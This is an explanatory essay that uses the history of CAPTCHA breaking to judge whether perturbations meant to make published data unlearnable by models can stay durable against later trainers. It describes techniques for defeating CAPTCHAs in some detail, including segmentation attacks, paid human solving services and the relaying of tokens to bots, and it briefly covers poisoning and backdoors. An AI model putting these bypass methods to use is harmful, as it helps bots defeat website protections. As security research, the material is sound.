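# What the CAPTCHA arms race predicts about data perturbations meant to resist model training

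## Background: CAPTCHAs, data perturbations and trainers who adapt

Data perturbation is a way to publish a photograph, drawing or text while trying to keep machine-learning models from learning from it. The owner makes a change that people hardly notice, chosen so that a model trained on the result learns badly. A CAPTCHA, an older device with a related purpose, is a short test that a website gives its visitors, such as typing out a line of warped letters, which people should pass easily and automated programs should fail.

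Suppose a photographer alters a thousand pictures in December 2026 to resist model training and posts them online. A company copies them the same week and trains a model on them in 2031, using methods that nobody had invented when the photographer chose the alteration. There is little direct evidence about whether the alteration would still work, because the tools are young. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) credits Fawkes, a program for face photographs, with popularizing the approach, and Fawkes came out in July 2020. CAPTCHAs have a much longer record. Since the late 1990s, operators (the sites that set the tests) have been up against solvers (the software, or the paid people, that answer the tests for a bot), and researchers have recorded which kinds of test solvers beat, when, and at what price. That record may make the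 photographer's odds easier to judge.

### What makes a test a CAPTCHA

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart". In the original Turing test, a human judge questions a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which; in a CAPTCHA, the judge is a computer too. *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004) counts any test as a CAPTCHA if a program can generate it and grade the answers, most people can pass it, and current programs cannot. The program can grade a test it cannot pass because it starts with the answer. It picks a word, draws it, then distorts the drawing, which takes little code, whereas software was bad at recovering the word from the distorted picture.

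In *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) wrote that a CAPTCHA should let about 90% of people through and an automatic script no more than once in 10,000 tries, and that the generator should produce millions of different tests a day. A script loses almost nothing when it fails, so one with a 1% success rate can still open 100 e-mail accounts in 10,000 attempts. They arrived at the one-in-10,000 figure by working out what it would cost to hire people to solve the tests, so the limit depends on money as well as on what software can do. In *Designing Human Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPS)* (2005), the same group wrote that a test does its job when it makes an automatic attack unprofitable. They also described a "sweet spot" of difficulty at which people still succeed and software fails, but warned that it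 might not exist and expected it to shrink over the years, since software improves and people do not get better at reading warped letters.

*CAPTCHA*, published by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues in 2003, gives a formal definition for cryptographers. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability above β, and if any program that passes it with probability above η would also give its author the solution to a hard AI problem. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that writing one is difficult. According to the paper, many of those researchers expect all such problems to be solved eventually. The definition therefore allows for a CAPTCHA to stop working but doesn't specify when.

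An operator can delay attackers by requiring several passes in a row. If the best program passes one test in ten, requiring two passes cuts its success rate to one in a hundred. People also fail more often, because someone who passes 90% of single tests passes two in a row only 81% of the time.

The "public" in CAPTCHA means that the solver may know the code and the data, and only the random choices behind each test stay secret. Von Ahn and colleagues give the example of PIX, a program that showed six photographs of one kind of object, such as a horse, and asked what they were. In that form PIX did not count as a CAPTCHA, because anyone with the public collection of labeled photographs could look up the pictures and find the answer. Distorting each picture at random before showing it would fix this. Most of the trouble with data perturbations comes from the same requirement, that a defense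 must hold up against someone who knows exactly how it works.

### How a model learns from labeled data

An image classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in a picture as a list of pixel values and puts out a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. In training, a computer feeds it a picture whose label somebody has already supplied, and calculates a "loss", a number that is large when the model gave the correct label a low probability. It then works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, and nudges all of them that way. It does this over and over through the whole collection. Written out, training on n pictures x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ is a search for the parameters θ that make the average loss small:

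min over θ of (1/n) · Σ loss( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

The trainer then checks the model on pictures held back from training.

This procedure doesn't require the model to rely on what a person would look at. If every panda picture in the training collection had the same faint stripe and no other picture did, a model could bring its loss close to zero by detecting the stripe, and would then miss pandas without one. Researchers call an easy pattern like this a shortcut. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes added noise designed to make models learn the link between the noise and the labels instead of the link between the pictures and the labels. A training picture altered for this purpose is called an unlearnable example. A model trained on such pictures does well in training but badly on clean pictures.

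### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

The idea that a tiny change can mislead a network came from work on models that had already been trained. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a picture that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixel values that would produce it. They got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, to label every picture in one set an ostrich, although the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. They named such inputs adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the term in the same way, and its standard example is a pair of panda pictures that look identical but get different labels.

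A color picture usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The customary limit on a perturbation allows each number to change by at most 8, up or down, which is about 3% of the full range. Papers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. For example, a sandy brown pixel with the values 200, 150 and 90 can end up with red from 192 to 208, green from 142 to 158 and blue from 82 to 98. That leaves 17 possible values for each, or 4,913 possible colors, all close to the original brown. In symbols, the limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the list of all the changes in a picture and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest one.

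Huang and colleagues adopted the assumption from earlier work that people cannot see changes within this limit, and *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still uses it. This convention is rough because it treats every part of a picture alike, whereas a viewer may see grain in a clear sky that would be invisible in foliage. A looser limit lets the owner alter the picture more, but the changes are more likely to spoil it. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists this trade-off among the main unsolved difficulties of the field.

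It may seem strange that changes this faint can matter at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only multiplication. Consider a very simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Now raise each value by a small amount ε where the weight is positive and lower it by ε where the weight is negative. Every product then contributes a little extra in the same direction. With n values and weights of average size m, the score grows by

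ε · m · n

The limit ε stays the same as pictures get larger, but n grows. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and one of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. With weights of the same average size, the same invisible change pushes the score 49 times as far in the larger picture. Random noise of equal strength does far less, because its effects on the score mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like this simple model for the same calculation to apply, and they changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, with a perturbation no bigger than the smallest step an 8-bit picture can record.

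An owner who wants to protect pictures exploits this sensitivity earlier, during training. An adversarial example alters the input to a trained model, while the photographer in the opening case alters the pictures a model learns from, and the trained model is then used on unaltered ones. Poisoning is the general term for planting training data to change a model's behavior. One form of it, the backdoor, changes the model's behavior only when a particular trigger appears. A protective perturbation is technically close to poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance, and Li and colleagues distinguish the two mainly by intent.

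The photographer cannot see the company's current model or any future one, so the perturbation has to be designed against an available model, called the surrogate model. The perturbation transfers if it also works on models it was not designed against. Szegedy and colleagues measured this for adversarial examples on pictures of handwritten digits. Perturbations that fooled one small network on every digit also fooled a smaller network of the same type on 20.3% of them, while random noise about 50% stronger fooled that second network on none. The perturbations fooled a network of a different design on 2.7% of the digits. They did transfer, but how often varied a great deal with the receiving model. The model of 2031 is another model that the photographer's perturbation was not designed against.

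### What the two defenses share

CAPTCHAs and data perturbations both rely on differences between what people perceive and what machines can do. For this reason, *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups unlearnable examples with CAPTCHAs that use adversarial perturbations. An ordinary CAPTCHA relies on software lacking a skill that people have, while a perturbation relies on software reacting to something that people overlook. Software that perceived exactly as people do would defeat both defenses.

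Zhang and colleagues expect the second kind of gap to last because, in their view, it comes from how networks are trained and ten years of new designs have not removed it. Even if they are right about networks in general, the photographer's picture could lose its protection, since every future model could have blind spots that the perturbation already on the picture does not exploit.

Both defenses also have to be tolerable to people. A CAPTCHA that defeats every program is useless if customers give up on it, and blind users cannot take a visual one at all. A photographer will not post portraits with visible noise across the faces. Human patience or eyesight therefore limits how strong the defender can make either defense, while machines keep changing.

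When a program learns to pass a CAPTCHA, the operator can replace the test, but the owner of a published picture can't replace its perturbation. Von Ahn and colleagues counted the ability to replace a CAPTCHA as an advantage over encryption, because a new solver does no harm to past uses of the test, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years, against programs not yet written. A published picture also has to withstand future programs. Huang and colleagues assume that the owner adds the noise once, at upload, and can change nothing afterwards. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) lists this as a handicap, especially when others know that the data has been altered. This leaves open how much of the CAPTCHA record applies to data perturbations.

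### Two kinds of trainer, and what "durable" means

How well a perturbation resists training depends on who trains the model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trainer. An oblivious trainer doesn't know about the protection and uses newer models as they appear. An adaptive trainer knows about it, or can run the tool that applies it, and trains accordingly. The tool is usually easy to get, because a protection meant for ordinary users has to be offered as a free program or a website. A trainer can feed it pictures, collect the altered versions, and study the pairs without knowing how the tool works.

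This resembles the position of a solver who knows a CAPTCHA's code, except that the CAPTCHA still keeps fresh random choices secret for every test. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues remarked in 2021 that the face-photo tools they examined had no effective counterpart to this, because no secret randomness for each user stopped what a trainer learned from one person's pictures from applying to another's. They called designing one an open problem, and added that it would do nothing against an oblivious trainer who waits. A picture's owner also has less information than a CAPTCHA operator, who can watch for a rush of fake accounts and suspect that a test has failed. The owner will probably never get to query the model trained on the picture.

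A claim that a protection is durable can be tested only if it names a trainer, a period and a burden on the trainer. It should specify whether the trainer is oblivious or adaptive and, if adaptive, what access the trainer has to the tool. The period starts on the day of publication, when the owner loses control of the picture, and should run for as long as the picture is worth training on. For a portrait, that could be as long as the face looks much the same. The burden is whatever the trainer must use or give up to learn from the data anyway: computing time, engineers' work, clean data bought or collected elsewhere, or accuracy. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring protection by such burdens instead of promising absolute prevention.

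A protection is durable if it keeps a stated trainer from learning usefully from the data for a stated time, unless that trainer spends more than a stated amount. Checking this takes two comparisons. The first is with a model trained on the unaltered pictures, which shows how much the perturbation took away. The second, which is easily forgotten, is with a model trained without those pictures. If the altered pictures add nothing to that model, the perturbation has done what the photographer wanted, however good the model is. The same terms apply more simply to CAPTCHAs, where the solver is a script or a hired person, the time is counted from when the operator puts the test up, and the cost is the price of a correct answer.

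## 1997 to 2014: distorted-text CAPTCHAs and the software that read them

In 1997 the search engine AltaVista had trouble with programs that submitted web addresses in bulk. Andrei Broder and colleagues at DEC, the computer company behind AltaVista, began asking submitters to type a line of slightly distorted characters. They wanted to stop only the optical character recognition (OCR) software then on sale, which turns scanned pages into text, so they gave their characters the flaws that a manual listed as causes of bad OCR. Von Ahn and colleagues later wrote that the test worked well in practice.

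The technology site Slashdot had similar trouble in November 1999, when it ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000.

*Up to the Challenge* (Robinson, 2002) traces the Carnegie Mellon tests to a conference call in September 2000. Udi Manber, Yahoo's chief scientist, described programs that advertised in Yahoo's chat rooms and opened free e-mail accounts by the hundred to send spam. The cryptographer Manuel Blum and his student Luis von Ahn came up with Gimpy, which showed visitors about seven distorted, overlapping words and required them to type three. Yahoo adopted an easier version, EZ-Gimpy, which showed one word on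 a cluttered background.

### The 2003 argument that a broken test is also a gain

Blum's group published its tests and invited attacks, as cryptographers do with their methods. In a 2003 paper, von Ahn, Blum, Hopper and Langford explained that if nobody breaks a CAPTCHA, operators can use it to tell people from programs, and if somebody does, they have solved a useful AI problem. The paper contrasts this with encryption, where a fast way of factoring large numbers would be useful mainly for breaking codes. The four researchers also hoped that stating AI problems precisely would help people solve them sooner, as they thought had happened with chess.

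They admitted a disadvantage of AI problems, which have no key length to increase. Someone who fears that 1,024-bit numbers have become easy to factor can switch to 2,048-bit numbers, but a CAPTCHA operator can only repeat the test or replace it.

Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, two computer vision researchers at Berkeley, tested the argument in September 2002 by writing programs that read both versions of Gimpy. Blum told Robinson he was "impressed" and "grateful". Manber could see the academic appeal, "but with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done." An operator pays for the test and has to deal with the spam when it fails, while a better reading program benefits anyone who wants to read cluttered pictures, including spammers. Yahoo was left with a broken test and did not introduce its second-generation test until August 2004.

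Breaking a CAPTCHA also probably doesn't require solving a hard problem. For a text test, the problem is to name the word in a distorted picture, given a fixed set of words and distortions. The designers proved that if no program can solve this problem more than a fraction δ of the time, no program can pass the test more often than that. The proof is easy because passing the test and solving the problem are the same task. But it covers only the chosen words and distortions, which can make the problem small. EZ-Gimpy used a dictionary of about 600 words, so a program guessing without using the picture would be right about once in 600 tries, nearly 17 times the one-in-10,000 limit that Microsoft's designers set.

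A few years later, Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad, at Newcastle University, broke several CAPTCHAs that the best OCR software on the market could not read. They succeeded almost 100% of the time by counting the pixels in each letter, a method that added nothing to what researchers knew about reading text. Von Ahn and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem. They conceded that they had no proof that a program able to pass Yahoo's test could read text distorted in other ways, and they urged researchers to look for general solutions.

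Blum was pleased because Mori and Malik's work used an advance in AI. The advance came before the CAPTCHA rather than from it, since Malik and a former student had developed the technique for recognizing objects in general. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003) describes each point on a letter's outline by roughly where the other outline points lie around it, and this description changes little when the letter bends. One program looked for likely letters, strung them together, and threw out strings containing three-letter sequences found in no dictionary word. It read 158 of 191 EZ-Gimpy pictures, or 83%. A second program compared whole words and read 176, or 92%.

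The whole-word program found the three required words 33% of the time on the harder Gimpy, where overlapping words obscured individual letters. The test used only 24 pictures, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Mori and Malik could generate as many pictures as they liked because the designers had published their code. A year later, Moy and colleagues, in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, raised the EZ-Gimpy rate to 99% and read 78% of the puzzles in Gimpy-r, a version with four separate letters.

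### Clean, cut, recognize

Both of those attacks targeted tests from Carnegie Mellon. In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2004), Chellapilla and Simard wanted a method that would work on many tests with little effort, and they did not use dictionaries. They worked at Microsoft, which had its own CAPTCHA to defend. For each scheme, they labeled 2,500 puzzles by hand and then followed three steps.

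The programs first cleaned the picture by turning it black and white and, where thin lines ran across the letters, applying a filter that removed thin strokes and left thick ones. Next they cut the picture into characters, a step called segmentation. They collected groups of touching black pixels, kept those about the size of a letter and, in some schemes, split groups that were too wide. Finally, a small neural network trained on characters cut out this way identified each one.

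A solver has to get all of this right to pass. If s is the share of puzzles it cuts correctly, r the share of characters it then recognizes, and n the number of characters, its success rate is roughly

s · rⁿ

For the e-mail service Mailblocks, with seven characters, that gave 0.888 × 0.959⁷, or 66.2%.

| Scheme (2004) | Cut correctly | Characters recognized | Average length | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
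| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.89% |

Even the lowest success rate is almost 500 times the one-in-10,000 limit. Recognition hardly varies across the schemes, while the success rate for cutting the text into characters ranges from 10% to 95%. The same network would have solved about 48% of Google's puzzles with perfect cutting, but 10% with perfect recognition and its actual cutting rate.

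Software solved recognition first because a solver only has to identify which of some 30 characters is in a frame, and it can generate unlimited labeled examples. In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) trained a network on 90,000 generated characters and compared it with 44 employees of a large software company. People and software did equally well up to a moderate level of small-scale rippling. At the next level, people did badly while the network still got more than 99.5% right. At the highest level, where many of the characters look like scribbles, the network got over 96%. When the researchers bent whole letters instead, both people and the network stayed above 85% accuracy, with the network slightly ahead.

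Cutting a puzzle into characters is harder than recognizing them because the software has to try many positions and determine whether there is a character at each one. Examples of characters are easy to collect, but there is no end to the things that are not characters, such as half of one letter joined to half of the next. Wrong candidates also multiply the possible readings. If software finds 20 plausible characters in a puzzle that has eight, there are 125,970 ways to choose eight of them. People separate characters without noticing, and Chellapilla and Simard found them "surprisingly good" at puzzles crowded with stray arcs. They concluded that designers should make letters hard to separate rather than hard to recognize, and Microsoft's own test followed that advice.

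### Arcs, lines and crowded letters

Microsoft first used its scheme for Hotmail registrations in 2002 and kept refining it. Each puzzle had eight capital letters or digits, surrounded and crossed by arcs as thick as parts of the letters, so that software would mistake arcs for characters. In *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008), Yan and El Ahmad correctly separated the characters in 92% of 500 fresh samples, taking about 80 milliseconds each on an ordinary desktop computer.

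They needed no machine learning for this. They made the picture black and white, filled one-pixel cracks in the letters, and cut wherever a column of pixels contained no ink. In each chunk they filled every connected piece with its own color to count the objects. Then they threw out the arcs, which tended to have fewer pixels than letters, lay close to the edges of the picture, and never enclosed a space the way A, B or 8 does. Every puzzle had exactly eight characters, so they could work out from the number of objects left how many characters were still joined, and they sliced the widest pieces into equal parts.

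One of these giveaways existed because Microsoft kept the thick arcs from touching the letters, which people would otherwise have struggled to read. Yan and El Ahmad estimated an overall success rate of 0.92 × 0.95⁸, about 61%, without running a recognizer on the pieces. They assumed 95% accuracy per character, a cautious reading of the Microsoft group's own results.

A variant of the attack had an estimated 60% success rate on a Yahoo test that joined letters with lines. It did worse on Google's test, which packed the letters together. It separated the letters correctly in only 12 of 100 puzzles, for an estimated success rate of 8.7%. Yahoo moved to crowded letters in March 2008, but the width of the text revealed the number of characters, and the estimated success rate on the new test was 25.9%. Crowding also makes the text harder for people to read, because "cl" can look like "d" and "rn"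 like "m". The two researchers judged that about 6% of Google's puzzles and 10% of Yahoo's new ones contained such a confusion.

By 2011 crowding was designers' best defense. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, tested it with Decaptcha, a 15,000-line program that took them at least a year to write. They collected 11,000 puzzles from each of 15 popular sites and paid people online to label them. They thought the one-in-10,000 limit unrealistic and called a scheme broken once software solved more than 1% of its puzzles. By that looser standard Decaptcha broke 13 of the 15, solving between 2% and 93% of each one's puzzles. The last three schemes required less than three hours of work and no new algorithm. eBay crowded its digits, but every puzzle had six digits of about equal width, so Decaptcha could guess where to separate them and solved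 43% of the puzzles.

Decaptcha failed completely on two schemes, Google's own and reCAPTCHA. Both crowded their letters together and varied their number and width. Yan's team published an effective attack on both later that year.

### reCAPTCHA and the end of distorted text

Von Ahn's group launched reCAPTCHA in 2007 as a free service for other websites, and Google bought it in 2009. Its first version showed two words, one whose correct reading was already known and one from a scanned old book or newspaper that OCR software had failed to read. Visitors couldn't tell which was which, so anyone who typed the known word correctly had probably read the other one too. Once several people agreed on a reading, it went into the digitized text. The people running a CAPTCHA were finally getting something useful from it, and it came from visitors who passed the test rather than from a researcher who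 broke it. The answers were also labeled examples of the text that software had trouble reading, which is what someone building a better reader needs.

People also found reCAPTCHA hard. When Bursztein and colleagues compared human accuracy on five schemes using a generous measure, people scored 72 to 75% on reCAPTCHA and 89 to 98% on the other four.

*Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a Google system for reading house numbers in street photographs. Older systems found the number, cut it into digits and recognized each digit in separate steps. Google's used a single deep neural network that took in the pixels and put out the whole number. The same approach transcribed the hardest category of reCAPTCHA puzzles with 99.8% accuracy. Google is the one CAPTCHA operator here that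 clearly gained from the outcome von Ahn and colleagues had promised, because it also had photographs to read. The approach was developed to read house numbers, not to exploit weaknesses in any CAPTCHA, so a test can fail because of progress made for another purpose. Someone training a model may likewise get past a perturbation without knowing it is there.

In 2014, *The End is Nigh*, by Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues at Google and Stanford, described a program that cut the text into letters and recognized them in a single step. It proposed many possible cuts, tried to recognize every slice about as wide as a letter, and chose an answer by a vote among the resulting readings, each weighted by the program's confidence. Apart from training on each scheme's characters, the researchers adjusted nothing between schemes. The program solved 55.22% of Baidu's 2013 puzzles, 51.39% of eBay's, 28.29%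 of Wikipedia's and 5.33% of Yahoo's. For reCAPTCHA, the detailed results give 22.67% on the 2011 version and 22.34% on the 2013 version, but the abstract gives 33.34%.

They also tested how far letters would have to overlap to defeat the program again. They gave online workers and the program six-letter puzzles at eight spacings, from letters that just touched to letters that overlapped by seven pixels. At the overlap where the program's success fell close to zero, people read fewer than one puzzle in five. Crowded text no longer had the "sweet spot" that Microsoft's designers had described in 2005, where people can read a puzzle and software can't. Bursztein and colleagues have since posted a warning that the attack techniques and design guidelines in their 2011 paper are obsolete.

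### How long each scheme lasted

Darknet, a security blog, reported that the payment company Authorize.net and the news site Digg switched to reCAPTCHA after the Decaptcha tests. Baidu responded by replacing its letters with hollow outlines, which Bursztein and colleagues found easier to break than the old design. In *Easy Does It*, Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues describe two new Google schemes that they designed mainly to be easier for people.

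| Scheme | Year deployed | First published break | Success rate | What the operator did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 2000 to 2002 | 2003, Mori and Malik (in the news by late 2002) | 92% | Brought in a second version in August 2004 |
| Yahoo, second version | 2004 | 2004, Chellapilla and Simard | 45.7% | Still used letters joined by lines in early 2008 |
| Google, crowded letters | By 2004 | 2004, Chellapilla and Simard | 4.89% | Fixed a weakness in 2008; Decaptcha scored 0% in 2011 |
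| Microsoft, arcs | 2002, with later revisions | 2008, Yan and El Ahmad | About 60% (estimate) | Asked for secrecy until April 2008 |
| Yahoo, crowded letters | 2008 | 2008, Yan and El Ahmad | 25.9% (estimate) | Asked for time to repair it |
| Authorize.net; Digg | By 2011 | 2011, Bursztein and colleagues | 66%; 20% | Switched to reCAPTCHA |
| Baidu, crowded letters and lines | By 2011 | 2011, Bursztein and colleagues | 5% | Hollow letters by 2013 |
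| reCAPTCHA | 2007 | By 2011, Yan's team | 22.67% (2014 program) | Heavier distortion by 2013, then image grids and behavior scoring |

Five rows of the table have a usable starting date. Researchers broke two of Yahoo's tests within months and EZ-Gimpy within about two years, while reCAPTCHA lasted about four years and Microsoft's scheme five or six. A typical test therefore lasted around two years, and tests fell fastest where researchers already had a method. The Microsoft figure is somewhat too high, because it counts from 2002 and the version that researchers broke was newer. A photographer would want a perturbation to last much longer than two years.

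The date of a published break doesn't reliably show when a CAPTCHA stopped protecting its operator. Researchers publish when they happen to study a scheme, and sometimes wait at the operator's request, while spammers with a working solver have every reason to keep it secret. Spammers may also never use a method that researchers publish. Bursztein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that reproducing their program would cost more than hiring people to solve the puzzles. Some breaks are easy to counter. Before Mori and Malik, Henry Baird and Monica Chew had adapted OCR software to solve about 20% of Gimpy puzzles, but it always solved the same ones, so the designers could have left those out.

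Commercial attacks are much less well documented. In February 2008 observers noticed a surge of spam from Windows Live accounts, and a security firm analyzed the program that was opening the accounts. It passed Microsoft's test 30 to 35% of the time, about half the rate that Yan and El Ahmad estimated for their own attack, which they were still keeping secret at Microsoft's request. The program sent each picture to a remote server, which returned an answer, and nobody outside the operation could tell whether software or cheap human labor was solving the puzzles.

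## 2006 onward: paid human solvers and the price of a solution

The program that opened Windows Live accounts in February 2008 passed only about a third of Microsoft's tests. It probably relied on software, because hired people do much better, but spammers could already hire people by then. The earliest sign of this identified in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) is a September 2006 blog post from the security company Symantec about an advertisement for a full-time CAPTCHA solver. Applicants were bidding about one cent per puzzle, or $10 per thousand, and the trade still quotes prices per thousand.

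Motoyama's group, at the University of California, San Diego, bought answers from eight solving services, signed up as workers at the websites that supplied labor to two of them, and interviewed the owner of a successful service, whom they call Mr. E. To avoid solving puzzles for spammers themselves, they sent each picture they received as workers back to the same service as paying customers, so that one of its regular workers would answer it.

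### From the bot to a worker and back

In one of their examples, spammers use a program to open Gmail accounts in bulk. The program fills in the registration form and sends a copy of Google's CAPTCHA picture to DeCaptcher, a retail service that charges $2 per thousand answers. DeCaptcher puts the picture in a queue at PixProfit, a website that pays workers $1 per thousand. A worker types the letters, and the answer goes back through DeCaptcher to the program, which enters it in Google's form.

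Paid solvers pass a CAPTCHA as its designers intended, by reading the letters. The test is supposed to let people through, whether or not somebody is paying them, so paid solving doesn't exploit a weakness in it. Making the puzzle harder for software doesn't stop these workers, and a puzzle too hard for them would also stop the site's customers.

Most sites now get their tests from outside providers such as Google. When a visitor passes, the provider gives the visitor's browser a token, a code that the site checks with the provider. Dan Woods of the security company F5, who signed up with the solving service 2Captcha in 2021 as both a worker and a customer, found that paid solving still worked. A worker passes the target site's test and gets the token, and the service hands it to the bot. Paul, Hossen and Hei (2026) explain in *ThermoCAPTCHA* that nothing ties a token to the device that earned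 it. A reCAPTCHA token lasts about two minutes, long enough to pass it on. They propose tying tokens to devices and testing for body heat with a thermal camera, which few visitors own.

Stefan Savage, one of Motoyama's co-authors, discussed simpler countermeasures in the comments under a Krebs on Security article (2012). Shortening the time limit would not work, he wrote, because a network round trip between the American West Coast and China takes about a fifth of a second, far less than the variation in how long ordinary visitors take. Blocking suspicious internet addresses would not work well either, because the worker's address never reaches the site and the bots spread their own requests over many addresses.

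Savage also doubted the popular story that spammers get their CAPTCHAs solved for free by visitors to pornographic websites. People had tried it, but he had seen no evidence of it on a large scale. A million answers were worth about $1,000 at the market price, and a site with that many visitors could earn two or three times as much by selling the traffic.

### What eight services delivered in 2009 and 2010

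Motoyama and colleagues submitted a puzzle to every service simultaneously every five minutes for up to 133 days. They collected about 7,500 puzzles from each of 25 popular websites and added some from reCAPTCHA. They had no list of correct answers, so they counted the services' most common answer as correct, and counted every answer as wrong if there was a tie. When they checked about a thousand puzzles by hand, they found that this method was wrong on just over 8%, so the error rates below may be somewhat too high.

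| Service | Price per 1,000 | Wrong answers (median) | Seconds to answer (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigate | $1.00 | 12.4% | 9.6 |
| CaptchaBot | $1.00 | 13.3% | 12.8 |
| DeCaptcher | $2.00 | 10.3% | 17.1 |
| CaptchaBypass | $5.00 | 13.4% | 15.9 |
| BeatCaptchas | $6.00 | 10.3% | 17.3 |
| BypassCaptcha | $6.50 | 19.9% | 14.1 |
| CaptchaGateway | $6.60 | 11.9% | 21.3 |
| ImageToText | $20.00 | 11.3% | 9.4 |

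Across all the services, the median answer took 14 seconds, and three quarters arrived within 20 seconds, well within most sites' time limits. Every service except BypassCaptcha got 86 to 89% right. The more expensive services were only slightly more accurate. CaptchaBypass and CaptchaGateway went out of business during the study, probably because rivals charged less.

Some of the high prices came from deals with the makers of spamming software, who built one expensive service into their product and took a share of the revenue. These deals were easy to get around. An independent programmer wrote an add-on that connected the Gmail program to DeCaptcher instead, which cut its users' solving costs by more than a factor of ten.

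The services could also handle large orders. Antigate answered 27 to 41 puzzles per second when the researchers sent it a heavy load of requests, and it rejected few of them. At 10 to 13 seconds per puzzle, that takes at least 400 to 500 people working at once. The researchers estimated that the whole industry could solve around a million puzzles a day.

Wages fell quickly. Advertisements offered workers as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007, about $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and commonly $0.75 in 2010, when some workers were earning $0.50. Almost anyone with an internet connection can type distorted letters, so employers moved the work from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Researchers checked where the workers were by sending the services pictures with instructions, in 14 languages, to type the current time. Of the 1,583 answers that gave a time, 78% matched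 the time zone that includes China. At one worker site, the 100 highest earners averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009 and $47 a month after the site cut its bonuses.

Mr. E told the researchers that half of his revenue was profit. Krebs on Security calculated that a worker who solved six puzzles a minute for eight hours without a break, or 2,880 puzzles a day, would earn between about $1 and $2.88 at the rates advertised in 2012.

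### Why software solvers struggled to compete

Researchers had beaten one text scheme after another by 2010, yet Motoyama and colleagues wrote that "the conscientious defender has largely won the war" against solving software. They were judging the software by whether anyone could make a living from it. In most security contests, such as those over viruses and spam, attackers keep producing new variants and defenders have to recognize them, which is usually much harder. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, because the operator produces new puzzles and the attacker has to write software that recognizes them.

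Suppose a service can either pay $10,000 for a program that solves a new type of CAPTCHA 30% of the time or pay workers $0.50 per thousand CAPTCHAs. The program pays for itself once it has saved $10,000 in wages.

Correct answers needed: $10,000 ÷ $0.0005 = 20 million

Attempts needed: 20 million ÷ 0.30 ≈ 67 million

The paper rounds the number of attempts to "over 65 million". A more accurate solver would need fewer attempts but still 20 million correct answers, because each correct answer saves the same small wage. Low accuracy also makes a solver easier to stop. Many forums blocked an address after five to seven failures, and an operator who saw the overall pass rate change over a few days could infer that someone was using a software solver and switch to another test.

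The researchers' main case is reCAPTCHA. On December 15, 2009, a security blog publicized a program by Jonathan Wilkins that could solve it. In the researchers' tests, the program solved 30% of 100 puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of 100 from late 2009. By January 24, 2010, reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles, and nobody updated the program to match. Recovering the cost of a $10,000 solver in those 40 days would have required half a million correct answers a day, about half of what the researchers thought the whole industry could produce.

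This is only one case, and the dates don't prove that reCAPTCHA changed its puzzles because of Wilkins's program, which was written only as a demonstration. But other evidence fits. In October 2008, Xrumer, a $540 forum-spamming program, could solve the standard tests of several major forum packages. The packages' makers changed their tests, and by June 2010 it could solve only one of them. Its author had added connections to two human solving services in August 2009. Mr. E also tried software, but gave it up as "a big waste of time" because new solvers stopped working too quickly.

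The table in the previous section measured how long a test lasted after an operator deployed it. Sellers of solving software have to worry about how long a solver lasts after the operator notices it. An attentive operator could make that time short, but only by replacing the test, which the owner of a published picture cannot do.

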